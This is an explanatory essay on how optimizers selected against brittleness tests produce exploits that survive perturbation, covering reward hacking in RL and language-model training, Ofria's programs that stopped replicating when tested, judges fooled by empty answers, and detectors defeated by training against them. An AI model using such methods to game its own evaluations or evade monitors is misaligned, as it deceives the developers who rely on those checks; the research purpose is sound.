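# What happens when optimizers are selected for passing brittleness tests: exploits that survive every perturbation

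## Brittleness tests and their use as filters

In machine learning and evolutionary computation, a brittleness test reruns a solution under slightly changed conditions to check whether it was gaming its evaluation. A collapse in its score is a sign that it was, because many solutions that game an evaluation depend on one small detail of the setup and fail when that detail changes. But once the test becomes part of the process that produces solutions, that process yields solutions that pass, whether they do the job properly or game the evaluation in a way the changes don't disturb.

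### Optimizers, scores and exploits

An optimizer is any procedure that produces candidate solutions and favours those with high scores. An evolutionary algorithm makes randomly mutated copies of its candidates, with more copies of those that score higher. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning rule shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. Best-of-many selection is a cruder method that generates, say, a thousand candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one.

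A designer wants a good solution, such as a robot that walks well, but the optimizer nearly always works from a proxy score that a computer can measure, such as how far the robot gets in ten seconds. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning in the newsletter Interconnects, notes that whatever the designer leaves out of the reward has a weight of zero.

An exploit is a solution that scores well on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted. An honest solution scores well because it does what the designer wanted; the term implies nothing about intentions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of exploits from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, an automatic program-repair system worked on a faulty sorting routine, using tests that checked whether the output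 numbers were in order. The evolved repair made the routine return an empty list, which the tests scored as sorted.

### Why changed conditions expose exploits

Suppose an engineer wants a controller for a simulated two-legged robot and scores each candidate by the distance it covers in ten seconds. The simulator advances time in steps of 10 milliseconds. At exactly that step length, a rounding error pushes the robot slightly forward whenever its heel touches the ground at a certain angle. A controller that doesn't exploit this error covers 15 metres, while one that makes the heel tremble at that angle covers 60, so the optimizer keeps the second. When the engineer reruns both with steps of 9 milliseconds, the trembling controller covers only 2 metres, while the other still covers about 15 because balance and friction work almost as before.

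Changing the step length is a perturbation, meaning a change in the test conditions under which a legitimate solution should still work. It exposes the exploit because the exploit, unlike walking, depends on a numerical coincidence.

The example is invented, but Lehman and colleagues report a similar case. A simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a handful of cells, which made the time steps so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The physics engine then pushed the cells out, which gave the robots free energy that they used to vibrate across the floor.

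The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for testing learning agents, was originally deterministic, so the same moves always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) studied the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this by memorizing the best sequence of moves found so far. The paper then introduced "sticky actions," which give the environment a 0.25 probability at every time step of ignoring the agent's new move and repeating the previous one. In Asterix, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a neural-network agent that responds to what is on the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's did not fall.

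The choice of perturbation mattered. Other researchers had randomized only the opening of each game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under that change, because everything after the opening remains deterministic.

Even a carefully designed brittleness test raises false alarms and misses some exploits. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a general-purpose test and compares its results with expert labels on 2,156 episodes from 15 reinforcement-learning environments. The test had a precision of 78.4%, meaning about a fifth of its alarms were false. Its recall was 81.7%, so it missed nearly a fifth of the exploits.

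### Diagnosis and filtering

A designer can use a brittleness test as a diagnostic or as a filter. The designer runs a diagnostic test once, on solutions that nobody selected or trained to pass it, and uses the results of a filter to decide what to keep, reward or train on.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) uses a brittleness test as a diagnostic. A language model proposed small programs for a graphics chip, a harness timed them on a few fixed configurations, and a loop kept each new version that beat the old one. After the search ended, Gallego ran the final program once on a configuration that the loop had not used. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 failed to carry the gain over to the held-out one. Nine of the 16 were tuned to the measured settings, often with an explicit branch for them, and had slower code for everything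 else. Another two showed no gain only because the chip was already running at its limit in the held-out configuration. The 30% failure rate is a rough figure because the study used one type of chip and ran one search per combination of task and model.

Gallego's searches also show that mentioning a diagnostic test in the instructions can be enough to invalidate it. Three task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake. Some of the winning programs then contained a branch written for exactly that configuration, and they passed the held-out check even though the loop never rewarded programs for passing it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, the branches it had prompted disappeared, and in one case the held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program.

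Using a test as a filter selects directly for passing it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, tried to stop their replication rate from improving. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. That helped, but rates kept rising because programs evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking rates along each line of descent and removing,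 in real time, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This is an anecdote without a control group, but it is an unusually clear case of a population adapting to a test meant to constrain it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) quantifies the difference. It concerns AI systems that may not have the goals their developers intended, but the same arithmetic applies to any exploit. Suppose one candidate in ten is honest, and the test passes 90% of honest candidates and fails 90% of the others. Out of 100 candidates, 9 honest ones and 9 exploits pass, so a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being honest.

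Now let the designer add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and assume that every exploit that fails is a small adjustment away from one that passes. Training will probably make the small adjustment. MacDermott's estimate for the share of honest solutions is then about 10%, where it started. (He is careful to call this a likely outcome and no theorem, since it depends on the path that training takes.)

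Discarding failures exerts much less pressure than training on them, though both are filters in the sense defined above. If the designer throws away each candidate that fails and draws a new one at random, the 50% figure still holds, because the procedure samples from the candidates that pass. Much practical selection falls between the two, since engineers look at which ideas scored well before choosing the next one. Even with random redraws, half of the survivors are exploits, and if the test's results are repeatable, running it on them again yields no new information.

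A diagnosis, by contrast, lets the designer repair the evaluation itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares language-model agents in ordinary and hardened versions of its environments, where hardening included better-protected evaluation code and restricted file access. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). This comparison doesn't establish whether agents trained in the hardened version would stay at 0.8%.

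### Accidents of the evaluation and faults in the scoring rule

The trembling robot depends on an accidental rounding error in the evaluation, but other exploits follow from the scoring rule itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, although most people take its aim to be finishing the race quickly. OpenAI's agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

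A brittleness test here would change the random seed, the drag of the water, and the starting places of the other boats. Under all of these changes, hitting targets still earns points and finishing still earns nothing directly. A particular trained boat might fail if the tester altered the targets' timing, since its circle depends on that timing. But an optimizer that trained under many different timings would still earn more from a lagoon full of returning targets than from the race, so it would probably produce a boat that adjusts its circle. To expose the fault, the tester has to measure something other than the score, such as whether the boat finishes.

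Walking robots have the same problem. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would develop limbs and walk. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A falling tower covers ground at any time step and with almost any friction. Sims removed the exploit by letting each body settle before scoring began.

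*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports both sorts of exploit in agents trained on the Atari game Qbert with a simple evolutionary method. One agent used the scoring rules by baiting an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform. It lost a life each time, but the kill earned enough points for a new one, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Another agent triggered a bug, whose cause is unknown, that made the platforms blink and the score climb towards a million. This agent scored poorly in 22 of 30 reruns from different starting conditions, as one would expect if the exploit were an accident. Yet the exploit had survived training in which each game also began with a random number of idle moves, since a few games near a million points outweigh many bad ones in an average.

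*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats a simulator bug as one more wrong assumption by the designer, comparable to a badly chosen reward. That seems right as an account of causes, but for a brittleness test it matters only whether the exploit depends on anything the perturbations change. Some of Sims's creatures could launch themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their own bodies together, because of an error in the collision code. The error was an accident, but the exploit would probably still have worked with new seeds or different friction.

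Robots trained in simulation face a final perturbation when they move to the real world, and Interconnects credits the gap between the two with preventing some of the most exploitative behaviour. An agent that works entirely in software, such as on email or bank accounts, faces no such gap.

### The strong and the weak form of the argument

An exploit is brittle if it fails under at least one of the tested perturbations, and invariant if it keeps its score under all of them, though it may still fail under others. The strong form of the argument is that filtering only replaces brittle exploits with invariant ones, so the share of honest solutions among the survivors does not rise. MacDermott's training example comes close to this. The weak form is that filtering changes which exploits remain and makes later tests less useful. Under the weak form, the survivors may still be better on the whole.

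Bayes' rule shows where the two part. Write $H$ for "honest" and $T$ for "passes the test":

$$\text{odds}(H \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid H)}{P(T \mid \text{not } H)} \times \text{odds}(H)$$

With MacDermott's numbers, the fraction is 9 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the resulting odds are even. Training on the test pushes the fraction towards 1, because it also produces exploits that pass. Both forms include this effect, but they differ on the prior odds. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a test can also raise the prior odds by steering the search towards good solutions early on. If training raised the honest share from 10% to 60%, the designer would be better off than with the 50% from discarding failures, even though the test would be useless as a measurement.

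There is already evidence against the strong form as a universal claim. Machado and colleagues retrained the Brute from scratch with sticky actions, and its performance still collapsed, because no fixed list of moves reliably survives random repetition. They proposed sticky actions as a standard for both training and evaluation, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, enables them by default. In the case of the circling boat, by contrast, an invariant exploit was easy to reach and earned more reward than the intended solution. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the optimizer can reach once the brittle exploits are gone, and on which features the designer randomizes. A small numerical model makes the first dependence exact, and Nick Jakobi's theory of simulation for evolved robots addresses the second. The experiments that follow, on robots, image classifiers,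 reward models and automatic verifiers, help decide between the two forms. The most informative ones measure true quality separately from the test, or withhold one kind of perturbation during optimization.

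## How a filter changes which exploits remain

Suppose an optimizer produces 100 high-scoring solutions, of which 60 are honest, 36 are brittle exploits and 4 are invariant exploits. A brittleness test passes 95% of the honest solutions, 5% of the brittle exploits and 95% of the invariant exploits. These figures are invented for illustration. A few brittle exploits pass because each run of the test tries only some of the possible perturbations, while honest solutions and invariant exploits occasionally fail by chance.

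| | Before the test | Pass rate | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 60 | 95% | 57 | 54.2 |
| Brittle exploits | 36 | 5% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Invariant exploits | 4 | 95% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Exploits as a share of the pool | 40% | | 9% | 6% |
| Invariant exploits as a share of all exploits | 10% | | 68% | 98% |

The first test removes about 34 of the 40 exploits, along with 3 honest solutions. Invariant exploits rise from 10% to about 68% of the exploits because most of the others are gone, even though their own number falls slightly. If the process stops here, the weak form of the argument holds and the strong form fails. The pool is much better, and most of its remaining exploits are of a kind this test can't find.

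*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports a small experiment on one-off selection. A language model gave five answers in each of 18 environments, and one of the five was selected using an automatically generated rubric (a list of grading criteria). In 5 environments the model gave no honest answer, so no selection rule could have helped. In the other 13, the selected answer was never dishonest. Overall, 28% of the selected answers were dishonest, compared with 44% for random choice. The experiment did not cover training a model on the rubric's scores.

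### The falling value of a pass

An honest solution passes with probability 0.95, and an exploit from the original pool passes with probability 5.6/40, or 0.14. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is honest by 0.95/0.14, or about 6.8, which raises them from 1.5 to about 10.

Now let the designer repeat the test with freshly drawn perturbations of the same kind. Honest solutions still pass 95% of the time, but most of the remaining exploits are invariant. An exploit therefore passes with probability

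$$\frac{1.8 \times 0.05 + 3.8 \times 0.95}{5.6} \approx 0.66$$

and the likelihood ratio drops to 0.95/0.66, about 1.4. A third test would have a ratio of 1.02. A designer who assumed that every pass was worth a factor of 6.8 would expect exploits to make up 1.4% of the pool after two tests, when the true figure is 6.4%. No number of repetitions brings it below 6.25%, the share that invariant exploits have when only they and the honest solutions are left (4 out of 64).

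The same problem arises in medicine. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* notes that repeating a test eventually yields an accurate diagnosis if the results are independent given the patient's true state. In the model above, the results are independent if we know which of the three classes a solution belongs to. They are not independent if we know only that it is an exploit, because an exploit that passed once is probably invariant and will pass again. For medical screening, *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive result with a different test where one exists.

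In the model, a different second test that only 20% of invariant exploits passed would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.3, nearly as good as the first test's. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that a few decent detectors could together match one very good detector if they are independent. Independence is hard to achieve. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for animal diseases, observes that tests built on similar principles tend to make the same wrong diagnoses.

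The ratio falls below 1 when exploits pass more often than honest solutions. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* calls such a test worse than useless, because the designer would do better to keep the first candidate without testing it. This could happen when the honest solution is easily disrupted and the exploit is simple. For example, uneven ground may make a walking robot stumble but not stop a tall, rigid body from covering distance by falling over.

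### When selection continues

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't stop after one test but goes on breeding from the survivors. Let each invariant exploit leave 20% more copies per generation than each honest solution, because it scores higher, and let the brittle exploits die out. Starting from the 57 honest and 3.8 invariant survivors, the ratio of invariant exploits to honest solutions after $t$ generations is

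$$\frac{3.8}{57} \times 1.2^{\,t}$$

The invariant exploits are in the majority after 15 generations, and after 20 they make up about 72% of the pool.

After 20 generations with the filter, the honest share is 28%, below the 60% at which the example began. This drop alone doesn't support the strong form of the argument, because the fair comparison is with 20 generations of selection and no filter. In that case, if brittle exploits have the same 20% advantage, exploits of both kinds outnumber honest solutions after only three generations, and about 4% of the pool is honest after 20. The filter therefore delays the point at which exploits become the majority by about 13 generations. A designer who stopped after 10 generations would have 29% exploits with the filter and 80% without it, but if selection continued long enough, almost the whole pool would be exploits either way.

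If invariant exploits instead leave 10% fewer copies than honest solutions, they fall below 1% of the pool by generation 20, and the filter works. Such a disadvantage is plausible for many tasks, because an exploit that works under every condition can't rely on the coincidence that made the brittle one score so well.

The 20% advantage could also come from the test itself. Suppose the designer repeats the test every generation, and honest solutions pass 80% of the time while invariant exploits pass 95%. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions then grows by about 19% per generation, even if both score the same.

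A constant rate of growth is a simplification. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models trained to write code and found that the initial rate of exploits did not by itself determine when exploits became dominant. That timing varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs.

The model also assumes that brittle exploits are eliminated. But an optimizer can adjust a failing exploit until it passes. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the 36 brittle exploits become invariant before the test. If $c$ is 0, exploits make up 9% of the survivors, as before. If $c$ is 0.1 they make up 13%, and if it is 0.5 they make up 28%. If $c$ is 1 they make up 40%, the same share as before the test, and the strong form is true.

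MacDermott's training example assumes this last case, since every exploit that fails lies close to one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that closeness alone doesn't determine the outcome. If passing the test earns one extra unit of reward, but the original objective scores the failing version ten units higher, the optimizer probably won't switch to the passing version. If the original objective scores both versions equally, one unit may well be enough.

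### Whether the search can reach an invariant exploit

If the pool contains no invariant exploits and the search can't find any, each pass is as strong evidence against an exploit as the first. In the model, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.05, or 19, for every test, and two tests would cut the exploits to less than 0.2% of the pool.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, argues that penalizing one bad solution tends to promote the most similar solution that escapes the penalty. This requires a search that would find the similar solution, a domain too rich for anyone to list all such solutions, and a designer who can't fully specify what counts as good. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet these conditions, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none of them is a substitute.

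In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how reachability affects which exploit a model adopts. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on maths problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For 14 such patterns, they recorded before training how often the model produced each one and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

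An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest expected number of rewards, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No pattern that began with fewer than about 1.9 expected rewards per step took hold in these runs. The original model produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the data for an earlier round of fine-tuning. In three comparison runs without the planted patterns, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. A flaw in a judge can therefore go unexploited for a whole training run if the model rarely produces answers that exploit it, though larger models and longer runs might exploit more flaws.

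They also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. This filter is narrower than a brittleness test, but it also removes one class of exploit and leaves the rest. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit won as before. In the other two, it blocked the previous winner. A different pattern won instead, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

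In six runs, a second exploit also became common after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often each time. The training method rewards an answer relative to the average of a group of eight answers to the same problem. Once most answers in the group use the first exploit, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can increase relative to it. Some of these second exploits started with as few as 0.9 expected rewards per step, so a low starting rate only delays an exploit.

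Exploits also took hold more often on hard problems. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the only difference was the set of problems, which was either hard or easy for the model being trained and came from somewhat different sources. In 7 pairs an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and in no pair did one take hold only on the easy problems. On hard problems an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer in its group, which gave it a large advantage, while on easy problems it competed with many correct answers. This supports the reverse case in the model, in which honest solutions that score well keep exploits from spreading.

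Herbicides act as a filter on weeds, and a mixture of herbicides tests each plant under several conditions at once. Some resistant plants have a mutation that protects the target of one type of herbicide, much as a brittle exploit works under a limited set of conditions. Others can break down many different herbicides, like exploits that are invariant. *From knowledge to action*, a review of herbicide resistance, calculates that if surviving a mixture takes two independent mutations, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a plant has both with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A plant with a general mechanism can survive the mixture without having both mutations.

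*Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off* (Comont, Lowe and colleagues, 2020) examined 132 populations of blackgrass, a weed of English wheat fields. Where farmers had used mixtures more heavily, specialist resistance mutations were rarer, and a protein that marks the general resistance mechanism was more abundant. Resistance to one of the three herbicides tested came only from specialist mutations and was lower where farmers had used more mixtures. Resistance to the other two came from both mechanisms and showed no overall relation to the use of mixtures. The filter succeeded for the first herbicide, but the results for the other two resemble the strong form of the argument.

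These are correlations, so other differences between the farms could contribute. But in a controlled experiment on a fungus that attacks plants, *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load* also found that mixtures of fungicides favoured broad resistance.

### Selection on the average and on the worst case

A test that runs a solution under many conditions has to combine the results, and the rule for combining them affects which exploits survive. Let an exploit beat the honest solution by $g$ in most conditions and fall short of it by $L$ in a fraction $p$ of them. Selection on the average score still favours the exploit when

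$$(1-p)\,g > pL$$

For the invented trembling robot described earlier, $g$ is 45 metres and $L$ is 13 metres. The robot would win on average even if it failed in three quarters of all conditions. The Qbert agent's bug survived randomized training in the same way.

A stricter designer rejects any solution that fails even once in $n$ random trials. An exploit that fails in a fraction $p$ of conditions then passes with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 37% for $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$. The designer needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of catching that exploit. An exploit that fails in 5% of conditions passes 100 trials only 0.6% of the time, so the one that fails in 1% is about 60 times as likely to pass. Whether an exploit counts as brittle or invariant therefore depends on the number of trials, and a stricter test selects for exploits that fail more rarely. A stricter test also rejects more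 legitimate solutions, since one that fails by accident in 0.5% of conditions passes 100 trials only 61% of the time.

Between these two rules lies conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes. *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes how a single parameter moves it from the plain average to the worst case. If the designer averages over the worst fraction $q$ of conditions, and the honest solution scores the same everywhere, the exploit still wins when

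$$q > p\left(1 + \frac{L}{g}\right)$$

When $q$ is 10%, the trembling robot wins only if it fails in fewer than about 8% of conditions.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) applied this idea to simulated robots. At each step, the method ran the robot in 240 simulations with different physical properties and learned only from the worst 10% of the runs. Doing this from the start made training unstable, so the method learned from all the runs at first. One-legged robots trained with a single body mass fell over when the mass changed slightly, but a robot trained on the worst runs hopped well at every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance. In another experiment, friction and other properties varied during training but mass stayed fixed. The robot still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied in training. The robustness extended somewhat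 beyond the perturbations used, at least in a task where the robust behavior, hopping, was also the intended one.

Even exact worst-case selection covers only the conditions that the designer varies. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studied the design of genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that act as logic gates in a cell. Flynn chose designs with a simulator that needs little compute, and used more detailed models built on laboratory measurements of individual gates as the reference. Flynn also made several versions of the simulator by perturbing its parameters, and applied conditional value at risk and other cautious selection rules across them. Of 608 selections, 61 were better than the simulator's original choice, 137 were worse and 410 were no different. In the largest library of gates, the rules changed nothing because every version of the simulator ranked the same design first.

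Flynn's proposed explanation is that perturbing a simulator's parameters doesn't fix errors in its structure. For example, the simpler simulator omits the burden that a circuit places on the cell's growth, and no change to its parameters adds this burden. The reference is also limited, because nobody measured the complete circuits in a laboratory.

One of Flynn's comparisons shows when further optimization helps. He scored the same selected designs against two references, on a scale where 0 is the best possible design and 1 the worst. As the search intensified, the loss rose from 0.56 to 0.67 when measured by growth burden, but fell from 0.31 to 0.20 when measured by how clearly the circuit separates "on" from "off". On the second measure, the design that scored highest in the low-compute simulator was also the best by the reference, so a stronger search led towards it.

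Checking the leading designs with a different model worked much better than perturbing the same one. When Flynn used about a third of the budget to re-score the fast simulator's top designs with the reference model, the average shortfall from the best achievable result fell from 0.305 to 0.016. He chose that fraction using the same data, so the gain on new circuits may be smaller.

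## Evolving robot controllers in noisy simulations

Like Flynn's simulator of genetic circuits, the simulators used in evolutionary robotics in the 1990s left out part of reality. Testing every evolved control program on a real robot was slow, so researchers evolved the programs in simulation and copied the best ones onto the robot. Some then failed because they depended on something that was true only of the simulation. The field calls the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. The real robot serves as a held-out check in these experiments.

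### Zero, observed and double noise

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey examined how random noise in a simulation affects the gap between a robot's simulated and real behaviour. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure ambient light. They built a simulation from measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved small neural networks for two tasks: driving fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or the four cylinders inside, and driving towards a desk lamp.

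Each task had three noise levels. At "observed" noise, the simulated sensors and motors had random errors about as large as those of the real robot. "Zero" noise removed these errors, and "double" noise doubled their standard deviation. Each combination of task and noise level had five evolutionary runs, and each evaluation averaged only two trials of 20 simulated seconds.

Jakobi and colleagues then ran the evolved controllers on the real Khepera robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten. They also scored how good the behaviour was in simulation after repeated testing.

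| Task | Simulated noise | Match with reality: average (range) | Quality in simulation: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 6.2 (4–8) | 4.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Observed | 8.0 (7–9) | 6.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 6.8 (5–8) | 4.8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 5.6 (4–8) | 6.4 |
| Light seeking | Observed | 7.8 (6–10) | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.4 (2–7) | 5.8 |

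The match was best at the observed noise level in both tasks. None of the ten controllers evolved at that level had a match score below 6, while six of the other twenty did. There were only five runs per combination of task and noise level, the ranges overlap, and the scores were subjective. But the mismatches followed a pattern. On the real robot, controllers from the noise-free simulation mostly moved more erratically than in simulation, and all but one of those from the double-noise simulation moved more smoothly or responded less.

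Noise also affected which strategies evolved. Without it, the runs tended to produce strategies that scored extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. Noise made their high scores rarer. At double noise, however, the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations, so selection became less accurate.

### Two exploits, one without noise and one with too much

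One obstacle avoider from the noise-free simulation relied on turning through exactly ninety degrees. There, the robot always reacted identically to the same situation, so it could circle the room indefinitely, and it scored well. Its network responded to obstacles on only one side, but this did no harm as long as the robot stayed on its circuit. On the real Khepera, no turn was exactly ninety degrees, so the robot could not settle into the circuit and ran into objects on the side its network did not respond to. Even a little motor noise in the simulation would have exposed this brittle exploit.

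A light seeker from the double-noise simulation had the opposite problem. It had a light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. If the lamp was to the left, the left sensor drove the right wheel and the robot swung left. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both sensors were only just lit. The network divided its inputs into bands, and both readings fell into the lowest one, which produced no drive. The robot could move forward only when both readings rose above that band at the same moment, which the extra noise in the simulation occasionally caused.

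A hypothetical example shows how much the noise level matters. Suppose each sensor's reading lies 1.5 standard deviations of the observed noise below the threshold, and the two sensors' errors are independent. At the observed noise level, each reading crosses the threshold in 6.7% of updates, and both cross together in 0.45%. With ten updates per second, the robot gets about one forward push in a 20-second trial. If the noise doubles, each reading is only 0.75 standard deviations below the threshold, and both cross together in about 5.1% of updates, or about ten times per trial.

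In simulation this controller was close to optimal. On the real Khepera it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and occasionally backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 for its match with reality, the lowest of all thirty.

The controller exploited the noise, which had become a dependable part of the environment. Rerunning it with new random numbers at the same noise level would not have exposed this, because the noise would still have pushed the robot. The controller passed a test with twice the real noise but failed at the real level, so a stronger perturbation isn't always a stricter test.

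Before the experiment, Husbands and Harvey conjectured that noise beyond the measured level might help by blurring the simulation's inevitable errors. Jakobi and colleagues called their own evidence for this conjecture inconclusive. Their simulation omitted some real features, such as the differences between individual sensors, yet many of the controllers still worked on the robot.

### Base-set and implementation aspects

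Two years later, Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997) proposed a theory of what to vary and when. It starts from the observation that a simulation has to be accurate only in the features that the controller uses.

The designer first chooses a base set of real interactions between robot and environment that should be enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The parts of the simulation that model these interactions are its base-set aspects. A simulation also contains details that have no basis in reality and are there only because the program needs some value to run. Jakobi calls these implementation aspects.

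The distinction between base-set and implementation aspects can be subtle. Suppose the designer knows that a sensor pointing in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13, but not how the values are distributed. The simulation has to return something, so the designer might make it return 7 every time. The range is a base-set aspect, but the constant value is an implementation aspect, and a controller that depends on always reading 7 will probably fail on the robot.

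Jakobi argues that two properties together are sufficient for a controller to work in reality:

- It is base-set exclusive, meaning that it depends on base-set aspects and nothing else.
- It is base-set robust, meaning that it tolerates the inaccuracies in how the simulation models them.

To get the first property, the designer varies every implementation aspect so much that a successful controller has to ignore it. To get the second, the designer varies every base-set aspect by a smaller amount, roughly in line with how wrong the model might be. Controllers that consistently score well across trials should then have both properties. Jakobi calls this the radical envelope of noise hypothesis, though he describes it more as a method for building simulations than as a claim that one experiment could refute.

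The variation has to happen between trials. Noise that changes ten times a second during a trial has almost the same average and spread in every trial, so a controller can rely on those statistics, which is how the light seeker succeeded. If the simulation had drawn a new noise level for each trial, from zero to double, the robot would have stalled in the low-noise trials. With the figures above, at half the observed noise both readings would cross the threshold together about twice in a million updates. Ordinary sensor noise during a trial is still necessary, but Jakobi treats its level as one more base-set aspect to vary between trials.

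A controller can be trained on only some of the possible cases of an implementation aspect, as long as those cases have nothing in common that it could use. An invariant exploit depends on some false feature of the simulation that stays the same in every trial, and Jakobi's method is meant to leave none. Domain randomization applies a similar idea to deep reinforcement learning by training agents in simulators whose parameters change at random from one episode to the next.

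### The T-maze

Jakobi's first test was a memory task. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor and passes a light on its left or right. The corridor ends in a T-junction, where the robot has to turn towards the side the light was on. The controller therefore has to store which side was lit while steering between the walls.

The simulation was deliberately crude, with about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. The robot's infrared sensors had a range of only about 8 cm, so it could not distinguish nearly every part of a T-maze from a long straight corridor. The simulation therefore used two separate corridors instead of a T-maze. The simulated robot drove a set distance down the first corridor, and the program then rotated it by ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, facing the wall.

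This shortcut put a false feature into the simulation. At a real junction, the corridor that the robot has just left opens behind it, but the simulated robot had a continuous wall at its back. An evolved controller could have used that wall to steer. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from this stretch of wall unreliable, so that in some trials they were at their maximum, in others low and in others random. He also redrew other features at the start of each trial:

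| Feature | Range | Kind of aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation |
| Width of the corridors | 13–23 cm | Implementation |
| Length of the first corridor | 40–60 cm | Implementation |
| Length of the lit section | 2–12 cm | Implementation |
| Starting direction | Within 22.5° of straight ahead | Implementation |
| Constant error in wheel speed | Up to 1 cm per second either way | Base set |
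| Distance at which a sensor stops responding | Roughly 7–10 cm | Base set |
| Distance at which a sensor reaches its maximum | Roughly 4–6 cm | Base set |

The error in wheel speed made the robot drift along a curve when it should have gone straight. A controller that replayed a fixed sequence of motor commands would have driven the robot into a wall, so a successful controller had to use sensor readings to correct the robot's course.

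The score was the average over ten trials of the distance covered, plus a bonus of 100 for each correct turn. The algorithm rescored both parents whenever they produced offspring, which made it harder for a controller to survive on one lucky set of trials. Reliable controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours of computing, while Jakobi estimated that the same trials would take more than 17 months on a real robot.

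He then ran one evolved controller on a real Khepera 60 times, with 20 trials in each of three corridor widths, and it turned the correct way every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, so a third of the trials tested the controller slightly outside the simulated range of 13 to 23 cm. Sixty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Because the trials used a single controller, they don't measure how often the method produces controllers this reliable.

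### The gantry robot

The second test used a robot at the University of Sussex, a camera on a motorized frame, or gantry, that moves like a small wheeled vehicle. The robot had to approach a white paper triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square beside it.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had earlier evolved controllers for this task on the machine itself, which took about 36 hours. The controllers were about 80% reliable under certain lighting, but failed if someone opened the laboratory's blinds. When the researchers hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, the controllers failed completely. They had come to depend on lighting that stayed much the same during evolution. These failures were not caused by a reality gap, because the controllers had not been evolved in simulation.

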